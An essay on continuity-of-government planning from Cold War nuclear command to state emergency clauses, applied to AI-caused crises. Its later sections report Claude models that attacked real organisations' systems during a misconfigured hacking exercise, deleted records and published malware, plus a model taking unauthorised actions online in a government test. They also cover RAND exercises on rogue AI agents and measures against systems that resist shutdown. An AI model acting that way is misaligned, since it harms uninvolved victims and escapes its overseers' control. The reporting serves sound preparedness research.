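# Continuity of government planning as a model for AI-era crises

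## Preserving command through nuclear attack, from the 1950s to 1991

Continuity of government is planning that preserves constitutional authority, and its ability to give orders, through a catastrophe. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union developed it for nuclear war, in which an enemy might kill most of a country's leaders in a morning, and governments later extended it to other emergencies. Individual agencies also plan how to keep doing their essential work during a disruption, a practice called continuity of operations. Since 2024, lawyers, security researchers and continuity professionals have begun to apply both practices to crises that artificial intelligence might cause.

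In *The Need for a Canadian Continuity of Government Policy*, Cunningham (2013) distinguishes continuity planning, which deals with a disaster that has struck the government itself, from emergency government, in which an intact government responds to a disaster that has struck its citizens. People often confuse the two. He says a complete programme must include reconstitution, the return from emergency arrangements to normal lawful government. He also asks that a programme be constitutional and reversible as well as robust. The most ambitious American programme of the Cold War met these requirements badly.

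Nuclear weapons made the problem acute because governments let very few people decide to use them. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, traces the American system of presidential control to Harry Truman, who had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Concentrating authority in this way guards against rash or unauthorised use, but it also means that a first strike that killed a handful of people could leave bombers, submarines and whole departments intact with nobody entitled to command them. According to an Air Force history that the US Department of Defense has released, slow data handling and poor facilities for consultation in Washington could have delayed a president's decision to retaliate and then left the fighting forces without strategic direction.

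In 1980, National Security Council staff had no recent direct evidence of whether Moscow would target the American leadership in an intercontinental war. They reasoned instead from Soviet planning for Europe, which ranked enemy command posts as high on the target list as enemy nuclear weapons. They concluded that any major strike on American forces would very probably include the leadership, and that a strike on the leadership alone was unlikely.

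### Successors, bunkers and dispersal

The simplest remedy is an order of succession, the fixed sequence of people who take over an office when its holder is dead, missing or cut off. It costs almost nothing, and everyone can know it in advance. The US Constitution leaves Congress to decide by law which officer acts as president when there is neither a president nor a vice president. Fortier (2003) told the Senate that the resulting list was flawed because everyone on it lives and works in or near Washington. One cabinet member stays away from the State of the Union address as a precaution, but a nuclear device in the capital on an ordinary working day might kill everyone on the list. Fortier expected generals, undersecretaries and governors to then make rival claims. The Continuity of Government Commission (2016) also judged the list inadequate for an attack that killed or disabled several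 of the people on it.

Dwight Eisenhower tried to enlarge the pool of people who could run federal agencies after a nuclear attack. A few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, he asked Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, to take charge of a federal communications agency if an attack came. Stanton had no experience of government. *Ike's Plan to Let Business Leaders Take Over the Country* (Ye, 2004) counts six private citizens, including Stanton, whom Eisenhower secretly recruited and empowered; other accounts give ten. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, explained that the president wanted outside competence to reinforce whatever parts of the government survived. The appointees would have run agencies and had no claim to the presidency. Because their appointments were secret, they might have found it hard to make strangers obey them.

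Successors needed somewhere to work, so governments built relocation sites. After an official committee reported in 1955 on the effects of the hydrogen bomb, Britain prepared an underground headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire as a reserve capital for a staff of 4,000. American planners also had relocation sites, but they came to doubt how useful these would be. In Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus, drawn up in the 1950s, they assumed several hundred nuclear detonations, 48 million immediate deaths and the loss of the White House and the Pentagon. They expected the relocation sites to barely function because of blast damage and radiation sickness among the people inside. Only critical communications would still work, and saboteurs would be attacking them.

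Plan D-Minus therefore relied very little on a central government. Washington's emergency planners would start a few programmes, such as measures against hoarding, and hand them to whichever state and local governments still functioned. A reserve of 1,700 trained public employees would staff emergency departments under heads the government had already chosen from private industry. The plan also needed the president to sign prepared executive orders, which included powers to detain people on an FBI list. But in Spade Fork, the September 1962 exercise that simulated these conditions, the first weapon to land struck at a presidential residence in Newport, Rhode Island.

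Britain gave up its single reserve capital, at Corsham, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Larger warheads and intercontinental missiles had made it unwise to gather the government in one place, however deep underground. Officials also now thought that the warning period before a war might last only two or three days, not the seven assumed in the earlier plan, which was too short to fill Corsham. Under the Python plan, which took effect on 1 May 1968, small groups would scatter across the country. Planners chose sites for their existing accommodation, independence from the national power and water grids, protection against fallout and distance from likely targets. They settled on two naval bases in south-west England, a castle in Scotland and a ship, either a helicopter support vessel or the royal yacht, that would collect its group from the Scottish coast. The groups might still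 meet at Corsham some time after the attack.

This kind of dispersal makes it much more likely that some part of the government survives, but less likely that the survivors can find one another. Each group needs working radio to learn whether it is all that remains of the government or only part of it.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

Successors, shelters and dispersal aim to keep a lawful commander alive or provide another. Pre-delegation instead gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions if they cannot reach their superiors. Eisenhower used it for nuclear weapons, beginning in the mid-1950s with air defence over American territory. He signed a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders, which he kept revising from January 1959 to May 1960.

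According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others, could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president if there was no time or means to do so. This applied if an enemy attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or launched a major assault on major American forces abroad. The permission ended as soon as the commanders could communicate with the president or his lawful replacement. An attack overseas did not have to be nuclear, so if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons on his own judgement.

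Letting commanders use nuclear weapons without waiting for the president meant that a successful strike on Washington would not prevent retaliation, but it also meant that a commander with a broken radio link and a false report of attack might start a nuclear war in good faith. Eisenhower saw this danger and repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that passing it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show his concern that it should not pass to the commander of a single army in Europe without his specific approval. Only six or seven senior officers were to read the instructions, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody. Each condition lowered the risk of misuse but made it more likely that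 the order would not be sent in a real attack. Eisenhower accepted the remaining risk because he trusted his commanders and did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

John F. Kennedy left the arrangement in place because he was unwilling to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, the general who had commanded the D-Day landings. Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version in March 1964 and, during that autumn's election campaign, denied that any such authority existed. By 1968 his advisers had reexamined the instructions. Burr recounts that if the president was dead or missing, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson in October, and the Joint Chiefs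 of Staff agreed unanimously. After about nine years of such standing orders, new instructions called for a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders, by contrast, centralised control of nuclear weapons from the beginning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks it almost certain that even the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. The command system's designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. From the late 1960s, however, Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which required launch orders to get through after Moscow had been destroyed.

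The Soviet solution divided the launch decision into stages. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry a launch order. On a warning of attack, or in a grave crisis, the leadership could send a preliminary command that connected the circuits. Leaders could send it without committing themselves to war, because it did not order a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions for a command centre to launch after that with its own codes and without a direct order from the supreme commander. Its equipment had to confirm that contact with him was lost, sensors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and he had to have given his permission beforehand, probably along with the preliminary command. Perimeter was one channel for sending the resulting order. Its command rockets would fly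 over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting launch codes directly to the silos in case every other link had failed.

Researchers dispute how much of this ran without people. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and described a small team carrying out mechanical steps while everything else was automatic. He pointed to a test on 13 November 1984, when a communications rocket fired from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. The test shows that an order could reach a missile without passing through the local crew, but not that the order could arise without a human decision. On that point the documents favour Podvig's account over Blair's. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, the Central Committee official responsible for military industry,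 complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received adequate attention; Podvig published the passage in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for such a system if the army had already tested one the year before. An early design included a timer that would launch the rockets unless somebody stopped it, but the planners rejected it because they feared that they might be unable to stop it. Nobody outside has established how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had to decide against firing.

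Blair compared the American arrangement to the Soviet one, and the two had similar triggers: lost contact with the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions at home. The important difference was that Eisenhower's commanders held their authority at all times, while a Soviet reserve post had none until the leadership activated it. This made the Soviet system safer in quiet times, but it would have failed if a surprise attack had killed the leaders before they sent the preliminary command. Critics of pre-delegation tend to overlook one advantage of the Soviet system. A leader who trusts that retaliation will survive him has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and Soviet procedure allowed him to wait for actual detonations before deciding.

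### A presidency on the move

By the late 1970s American planners doubted that a president in Washington could survive long enough to command anything. According to a 1978 Defense Science Board report cited in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, he would have to choose between directing the forces until the missiles killed him and trying to escape. Nuclear detonations might also destroy his helicopters and the airborne command post meant to carry him. The State Department's Office of the Historian records that false alarms of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 added to the worry.

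On 30 June 1980 Jimmy Carter signed a new order on continuity of government, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980). Earlier plans had mostly concerned helping leaders survive a single attack. Carter wanted a presidency that could survive repeated attacks over a long period while commanding the forces, negotiating with enemies and allies, and running domestic affairs and the recovery. The system was to support at least five possible successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to work out how to locate, contact and authenticate scattered successors so that everyone could tell which of them was legally president.

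The National Security Council staff had already compared places a successor might work. They assumed that the Soviet Union would fire as many warheads as it needed at the relocation sites, whose addresses were public. A converted missile submarine could hide, but it could transmit little, and connecting it to the warning networks would reveal its position. A ship's radio emissions could also reveal its position, and an enemy submarine would probably follow any ship known to have the role. A president on an airborne command post could direct forces but probably could not also act as head of state and chief executive. The staff rated the other options on their chance of surviving, ability to last 30 days without resupply, fitness for the work and cost.

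| Where the successor would work | Survival | Endurance | Fitness for the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
| Prepared land sites, stationary | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
| Prepared land sites, moving between them | Moderate to high | Good | Moderate to good | Low to high |
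| Ordinary buildings, stationary | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
| Ordinary buildings, moving between them | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
| Road convoy, constantly moving | High | Poor | Poor | High |

After 25 years of digging bunkers, the staff favoured moving each successor at random among motels, schools and armouries with two to four portable sets of communications equipment, though they called this only a starting point. Movement and concealment protect a leader, but leading requires staff, records and heavy radio traffic that an enemy can detect, so no option won outright in the ratings. Getting people out of Washington also remained unsolved. After a joint civil and military exercise, Macy, the director of FEMA, reported that the helicopter plans for dispersing successors needed another look.

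### Reagan's secret successors

In a secret directive of 14 September 1982, Ronald Reagan set up the National Program Office to put the concept into practice. Vice President George Bush headed the committee that oversaw it, and its initial $2.7 billion came from hidden budgets. Most of the money went on communications vans that could move often and start work quickly. Until then, protected communications had relied heavily on buried cables, fixed radio stations and satellites, which a large attack might destroy or disrupt. Engineers therefore looked at more unusual methods, such as bouncing signals off meteor trails.

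The office also prepared teams of officials to take over the government. In ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004), the journalist James Mann described three teams of about 50 officials, each with a chief of staff and a cabinet member who would become president. If war seemed imminent, the teams would leave Washington for different places, and if Soviet missiles hit one team, the next would take over. Mann (2004) reported in *The Armageddon Plan* that Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, disappeared for three or four days at least once a year during the 1980s to practise. Officials activated a version of the plan on 11 September 2001.

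In a passage of his book reproduced by The American Conservative, Mann called the programme "extralegal and extraconstitutional", because neither the Constitution nor any federal law provided for choosing a president in this way. The Constitution leaves the order of succession to Congress, which had set one by statute. That order places the Speaker of the House ahead of the whole cabinet, but a team might have proclaimed its cabinet member president while the Speaker was alive in another state. The country would then have had rival claimants to the presidency, which an order of succession is meant to prevent.

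CNN reported in November 1991 that the secret list would apply only if every legal successor was incapacitated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Had Secret Succession List, Network Says*. The list included the former senator Howard Baker, the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick and the former CIA director Richard Helms. In CNN's account the planners were filling a gap in the law, whereas in Mann's they were prepared to bypass it, in both cases without Congress's approval.

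The planners had a serious reason for secrecy. By the reasoning of the 1980 staff paper, a successor's survival depended on how well the enemy could find him, and any published site could be counted as destroyed. This justifies hiding locations, routes and radio frequencies, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the succession rule itself from Congress, since a statute could have set the order of succession without disclosing where anyone would be. The existing successors were already public, which weakens the possible objection that a longer public list would tell the enemy whom to hunt. Keeping the rule secret also meant that a general who received an order from an unfamiliar president would have had no published law to check it against.

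## Continuity of operations for any emergency, 1991 to 2026

American planners kept their continuity programme after the Soviet Union, the enemy for which they had bought vans and trained successor teams, dissolved in December 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), George H. W. Bush issued a directive on enduring constitutional government in June 1992, and Bill Clinton replaced it in October 1998. Ronald Reagan had already widened the programme's scope in 1988, when he ordered every agency head to arrange for succession, safe records and emergency facilities in any national security emergency, which included natural disasters and technological failures.

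While planning for a nuclear attack starts from which sites the enemy will hit and how much warning there will be, planning for any emergency starts from essential functions, the short list of tasks that a government or agency must keep performing whatever happens. For each task, planners identify the people, equipment, records and buildings it needs and arrange a substitute for anything they might lose. A payments office that loses its building needs another one, whether the cause was a bomb or a burst water main. The method can therefore cope with causes that nobody foresaw, as long as the substitute survives. It works much less well against a cause that affects both the original and the substitute, such as malicious software that a nightly backup copies to the reserve site.

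### The test of 11 September 2001

At 9:59 that morning, an officer from the White House Military Office passed on a request to begin continuity of government measures, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. Secret Service agents had already hurried Vice President Dick Cheney into a shelter under the White House. George W. Bush, who had been visiting a school in Florida, flew to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska before returning to Washington that evening.

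Communications were unreliable. Bush told the commission that he could not reach his defence secretary for a time and that his line to Cheney's shelter kept cutting off. Cheney authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. Both men said that Bush had approved this in an earlier call, but the commission found no documentary evidence of the call. Although the president and vice president were both alive and in office, the officers who received the order did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it.

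The order of succession stayed intact but came under strain. Robert Byrd, who was third in line as president pro tempore of the Senate, went home. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and fourth in line, was in Peru and was largely unable to talk to Washington on the long flight back.

Bush then set up what the press called a shadow government. According to Ye, it consisted of 75 to 150 existing government officials working in mountainside bunkers outside the capital. They came from every executive department and served in rotation at two sites, where their families could reach them only through a toll-free number. The administration did not acknowledge the arrangement until 1 March 2002, and Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said nobody had told him about it.

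The political scientist Larry Sabato later wrote that the plan had "failed outright" that day. That is fair about the communications but too harsh about the relocation, which put a reserve staff in place. The reserve staff never had to take over, so the events of 2001 do not show whether it could have governed.

### Eight national functions and four levels of readiness

On 4 May 2007, Bush signed the White House's *Directive on National Continuity Policy*, also known as National Security Presidential Directive 51. It created a single National Continuity Coordinator and listed eight National Essential Functions. These require the government to keep the Constitution and its three branches working, provide visible leadership, defend the country, and maintain relations with other nations. The government must also protect the homeland and bring attackers to justice, respond to and recover from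 disasters, stabilise the economy, and provide federal services for health, safety and welfare. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 40, of 15 July 2016, kept the eight functions.

The press copy of the White House's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive* (2007) defines continuity of government more narrowly than ordinary usage does, as an effort within the executive branch alone to keep the eight functions going during a catastrophic emergency. A third term, enduring constitutional government, covers cooperation among the president, Congress and the courts. A continuity of government programme can therefore succeed, in this sense, while Congress has no quorum. Sabato's main complaint was that the Constitution has no quick way to replace members of the House if an attack kills a great many of them.

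Bush's directive also introduced a readiness scale, COGCON (continuity of government readiness conditions). Garrett Graff describes its four levels in *Raven Rock* (2017), his history of American continuity planning. Level 4 is normal peacetime. At level 3, which applies during the State of the Union address, some officials must tell a watch office where they are. At level 2, staff deploy to relocation sites on four hours' notice, and at level 1 they fully staff the bunkers. The Department of Energy's *Continuity of Government Readiness Conditions (COGCON)* defines the levels mainly by emergencies in or threats to the Washington area, although the scale also applies to anything that affects the national functions. The scale suits a crisis that gives warning and has a location, but sending staff to a bunker achieves little if the problem is in a network that the bunker also uses.

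### One department's plan

FEMA turned the policy into rules for agencies, beginning with *Federal Continuity Directive 1* (2008), which covered "all-hazards emergencies". The Department of Energy's *Continuity Programs* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, shows what those rules now require of one agency. Some of the department's functions cannot be delayed, because it maintains the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration.

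Each headquarters plan has eleven parts:

- programme management and procedures
- essential functions
- orders of succession
- delegations of authority
- communications and information systems
- essential records
- alternate locations
- human resources
- devolution
- reconstitution
- tests, training and exercises

An order of succession transfers a whole office, while a delegation transfers only the powers it names. Government lawyers must approve both. Alternate sites must be fully working within 12 hours of activation and able to keep operating for at least 30 days. The plan must set out who decides to activate it and what signs they should act on, whether or not there is warning, both during and outside working hours.

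Relocation moves an organisation's staff to another building, while devolution transfers its essential functions to staff who are already elsewhere. Every two years, an office in Washington prepares for devolution by mapping how each of its functions works and what it depends on. It works with the department's continuity office to arrange a partner far enough away to escape the same disaster, and signs an agreement with that partner on which responsibilities will transfer. It then gives the partner its analyses and the necessary information on contracts, staff and records, and helps train the people who would take over. They train every year and exercise at least every two years.

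FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) lists two ways to begin the transfer, called active and passive triggers. With an active trigger, the White House or the agency's leaders decide to devolve. With a passive trigger, nobody can reach the leaders, and staff act because events have met preset criteria. Authority over some or all essential functions then passes to the distant group. Since its members don't have to travel, the group can start at once and handle the work while other staff are still traveling. The office must account for its continuity staff within 12 hours and for everyone else in the affected area within five days.

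A passive trigger is similar to Eisenhower's pre-delegation, but for civilian agencies. A broken communications link can activate it by mistake, and if the headquarters is still working, two groups may then give orders under the same authority. FEMA requires each plan to specify how and when control passes to the devolution site and back.

Reconstitution starts before any disaster, when the agency appoints a manager and a team separate from the people who will run the emergency operation. After the event, the team assesses the damage and offers the leadership courses of action. It then carries out the chosen one, which may mean repairing the old building or finding a new one, hiring replacements, restoring records and moving functions back in order of priority. Finally, the agency reviews what happened and revises its plans. The Energy Department adds nothing to these four phases. They deal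 with premises, personnel and files, and set no deadline for ending emergency arrangements. Beyond the requirement to hand back devolved responsibilities, they do little to meet Cunningham's test that a programme lead back to normal lawful government.

Since 2020 the emphasis has shifted from relocation and devolution to spreading the work out in advance. In the White House's *Governance and Integration of Federal Mission Resilience* (2020), Donald Trump ordered agencies to be able to perform the national functions continuously, which an agency that needs 12 hours to move cannot do. FEMA's planning framework, the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023), groups what a function needs into staff, equipment, information and sites, so that planners can look for single points of failure in each. FEMA now encourages agencies to spread staff and sites across regions full-time, but concedes that some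 operations cannot be distributed and that spreading others may only shift the risk.

### Which policy is in force

The legal position has been unclear since January 19, 2025, when Joe Biden, on his last full day in office, revoked five of the eight sections of Trump's 2020 order. The published text refers to a new memorandum of the same date, also titled "National Continuity Policy", and to a Restricted Principals Committee described in it. That memorandum, number 32, is not public, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of Biden's known memoranda stops at number 25.

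Two months later Trump ordered a review. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), Executive Order 14239 of 18 March, gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September, to review all national continuity policies and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The order lists Biden's memorandum among these policies but does not mention Obama's directive, which suggests the memorandum had replaced it. Trump also complained of "overlapping and overbroad" lists of functions, including the list of eight national ones, and gave the homeland security secretary a year to propose changes.

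No new continuity directive has been made public. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the same order had demanded within 90 days, came out in June 2026, about a year late, and does not mention one. Two months later, the Department of Energy still listed Obama's 2016 directive among the documents "currently in circulation" and based its plans on the functions that Trump had criticised. The list is weak evidence of what is legally in force, because it also cites the 2020 order without noting that Biden had revoked most of it. It is better evidence that agencies keep following the 2016 directive and the FEMA rules of 2023 and 2024 until they receive new ones.

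If agencies applied the strategy to continuity, it would change more than the paperwork. The strategy says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and calls for a register of quantified risks, drawn from realistic assessments and not from "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The case for this is good in flood defence, where past losses show where money does the most good. But continuity planning exists for extreme cases, and a register built on measured frequency would rank the loss of the capital, or any disaster without a precedent, near the bottom. The strategy also calls for command to be distributed across the country's regions, which is hard to justify except by an extreme scenario.

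### Keeping a state's records abroad

American plans treat essential records as one of eleven parts. In a country that keeps its registers only in digital form, losing them could leave officials unable to prove who is a citizen or who owns a house. Estonia borders Russia and suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases in a Luxembourg government data centre. These databases include the population, land, business and pension registers, the treasury's system and the official gazette in which laws take effect.

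Estonians call the site a data embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention protects diplomatic missions but was not designed for server rooms, so the two governments wrote similar protections into their own treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg's courts cannot have the equipment or data searched or seized. If an invader took Tallinn, a government in exile would still hold an authentic record of the state's laws, people and property. It would also need staff with the credentials to use that record and keep services running.

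Ukraine had no such treaty when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Its law had required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament lifted the restriction a week before the invasion. According to Amazon, its staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London on the day of the invasion to list the most important registers, including population, land and tax records. The company then sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland. By that summer, it said it had saved about 10 petabytes of data from ministries, universities and businesses. Microsoft, which also hosted Ukrainian data, reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

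The copies protected Ukraine's records from missiles but had weaker legal protection than Estonia's, because they relied mainly on contracts with foreign companies and on the laws of the countries where the servers stood. Ukraine's peacetime rule of keeping data at home guarded against foreign courts and spies, but in wartime it would have left the data within range of the Russian army. The transfer did not preserve command, which depended on Volodymyr Zelensky and his ministers staying in Kyiv and being seen there.

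### What exercises show

FEMA requires American agencies to hold an exercise every year for each function that supports the eight National Essential Functions, and every two years for their other essential functions. Agencies also test their alert lists monthly and their communications quarterly. These drills reliably find dead phone numbers, expired passwords and backup generators that will not start. They are much weaker evidence that an agency could govern through a catastrophe, because participants usually know the date in advance, their families are safe, and the rest of the country is working.

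The agencies also do much of the evaluation themselves. An agency's continuity coordinator and the person responsible for the function validate the report on each exercise. Energy Department offices sign to certify that they took part in the annual move to an alternate site, which establishes that people went there. FEMA's evaluators assess each agency every two years and can see its exercise reports, which are not available to the public.

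Outside reviews have found basic faults in agencies' continuity plans. In February 2004 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the plans of the main federal agencies. The number of essential functions in a single plan ranged from 3 to 399, and some plans included tasks such as writing speeches but left out important public programmes. These faults remained despite official guidance and a real emergency in 2001. FEMA later addressed the problem with rules on how to identify and rank functions, but no comparable public audit shows how well agencies have followed them.

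Secrecy prevents even people whose job is to check the plans from reading them. In July 2007 Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Committee on Homeland Security, and the committee's chairman signed a letter asking that DeFazio be allowed to read the classified part of the continuity plan. The White House refused. Outsiders can read what a plan must contain, but they therefore cannot check whether the successors in one department's plan would accept orders from those in another's.

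## Continuity law and crisis plans applied to AI emergencies, 2024 to 2026

Federal continuity directives bind the executive branch, but 35 US states also have continuity clauses in their constitutions. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, by the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), examines how state legislatures could use these clauses in a crisis caused by AI. Frazier focused on legislatures because, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governors in many states lost some of their freedom to act in emergencies.

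Most of the clauses follow a template that federal civil defence officials sent to the states in 1959. *State Constitutions and Legislative Continuity in a 9/11 World* (Daleo, 2009) reports that fourteen states approved a clause on 8 November 1960, and that all 35 states with a clause had adopted it by 1966. In an emergency resulting from enemy attack, the template lets a legislature arrange temporary successors for any public office and take other measures "necessary and proper" to keep government operating. The legislature may depart from the state constitution wherever it judges that compliance would be impracticable or too slow. It must first pass a law to use these powers. By 2009, eleven states had passed laws suspending their quorum rules after an attack, so that a few survivors could legislate. Eleven had provided for unelected substitutes to take the seats of missing legislators.

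Courts have rarely interpreted the clauses because legislatures have rarely used them. Daleo found no successful use and no ruling on their meaning by 2009. Frazier reads them with the methods of the New Haven School, which interprets a rule by the policy goals it serves and draws on disciplines outside law. In *States need to define emergency*, a column for general readers, he reduces the difficulty to two questions: who decides that a period of emergency exists, and which events can create one. He thinks the legislature most likely decides, although a few states have given that power to the governor alone. The second question is harder because voters in the 1960s had a nuclear attack in mind, so "enemy" probably meant another country. Frazier fears that legislators will broaden or narrow the word's meaning to suit themselves. He wants states to define their terms before a crisis or repeal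 the clauses.

### A blackout with no enemy behind it

Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, enter the control systems of power and water companies and cut off supplies across a state. Investigators find that no government or terrorist group directed the agents. Half the legislators cannot reach the capital, and the rest want to lower the quorum to pass emergency spending.

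The Ohio Constitution's *Continuity of government operations in emergencies caused by enemy attack* (1961) would not help them. An Ohio statute defines an attack broadly enough to include sabotage and "other weapons or processes", which could describe what the agents did, but the attack must come from an enemy of the United States. The Arizona Constitution's *Continuity of governmental operations in emergency* also requires an enemy attack. If it applied, it would give legislators more power than Ohio's clause, because it includes the template's permission to depart from the constitution. Daleo concludes that such clauses do not cover a technological disaster unless an enemy caused it. Legislators could stretch the clause in the way Frazier fears by calling the agents themselves the enemy, and they might succeed because courts often defer to a legislature's reading of its own constitution.

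The New York Constitution's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* also covers "disasters (natural or otherwise)", so a long failure of power and water would probably qualify regardless of its cause. The Louisiana Constitution's *Continuity of Government* is broader because it doesn't mention attack or disaster. It applies "in periods of emergency" until the normal processes of government can resume.

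Even so, the quorum requirement would not drop automatically in any of the four states, at least under the laws Daleo collected in 2009. Ohio and New York had passed no law to suspend it. Arizona and Louisiana had, but both laws applied only after an attack by an enemy of the United States. Louisiana had widened the definition in its constitution in 1974 but left the old one in its statute, so its legislators would have needed a full quorum to pass a law lowering the quorum. A state that wants to prepare for AI emergencies has to amend its statutes as well as its constitution while its legislature can still meet.

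### The test intrusions of 2026

Small-scale intrusions with no hostile actor behind them have already happened. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had given each model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

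These incidents are good evidence that an intrusion can happen without anyone intending to harm the victim. A company that finds its records deleted cannot tell from the damage whether a foreign intelligence service or a badly configured test was responsible. The incidents are poor evidence that AI agents would black out a state unprompted, because people had told these models to attack something and the damage fell far short of a disaster.

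Anthropic had complete records of what its models did and still needed time to understand them, whereas state officials facing a blackout would have only hours and probably no transcripts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts before reporting three of the incidents on 30 July, but missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

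### RAND's rehearsals of an unattributed attack

The American research organisation RAND has rehearsed what senior officials might do under this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 players. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

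The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore have mobilised against a country whose cooperation it needed a week later.

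Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications. Players in all four runs wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and a prepared plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Players in one run also said the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need a separate, trusted means of communication. Continuity planners have wanted the same things since the 1950s, but in this scenario a backup that shares software or network connections with the original could fail with it.

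The exercises show what informed people ask for, which is weaker evidence than a trial of whether it works. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The committee's members were also all alive, in the same room and able to hear one another, advantages a real committee might lack. RAND has a larger set of exercises to draw on, with 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios by Girven's count.

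Plans that activate without orders need a trigger that staff can recognise. The Soviet Perimeter system relied on sensors that detected nuclear explosions, and FEMA's passive triggers rely on preset criteria. For AI loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers first agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that governments consider making developers report incidents. Without agreed criteria, a passive trigger for AI emergencies would either fail to activate in a real emergency or activate during an ordinary network failure.

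### Surviving one's own shutdowns

Officials who believe that an AI system is out of control may have to shut down infrastructure that people need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. It also distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system works against human control.

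| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Measures for an accident | Measures against a system that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little, at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
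| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

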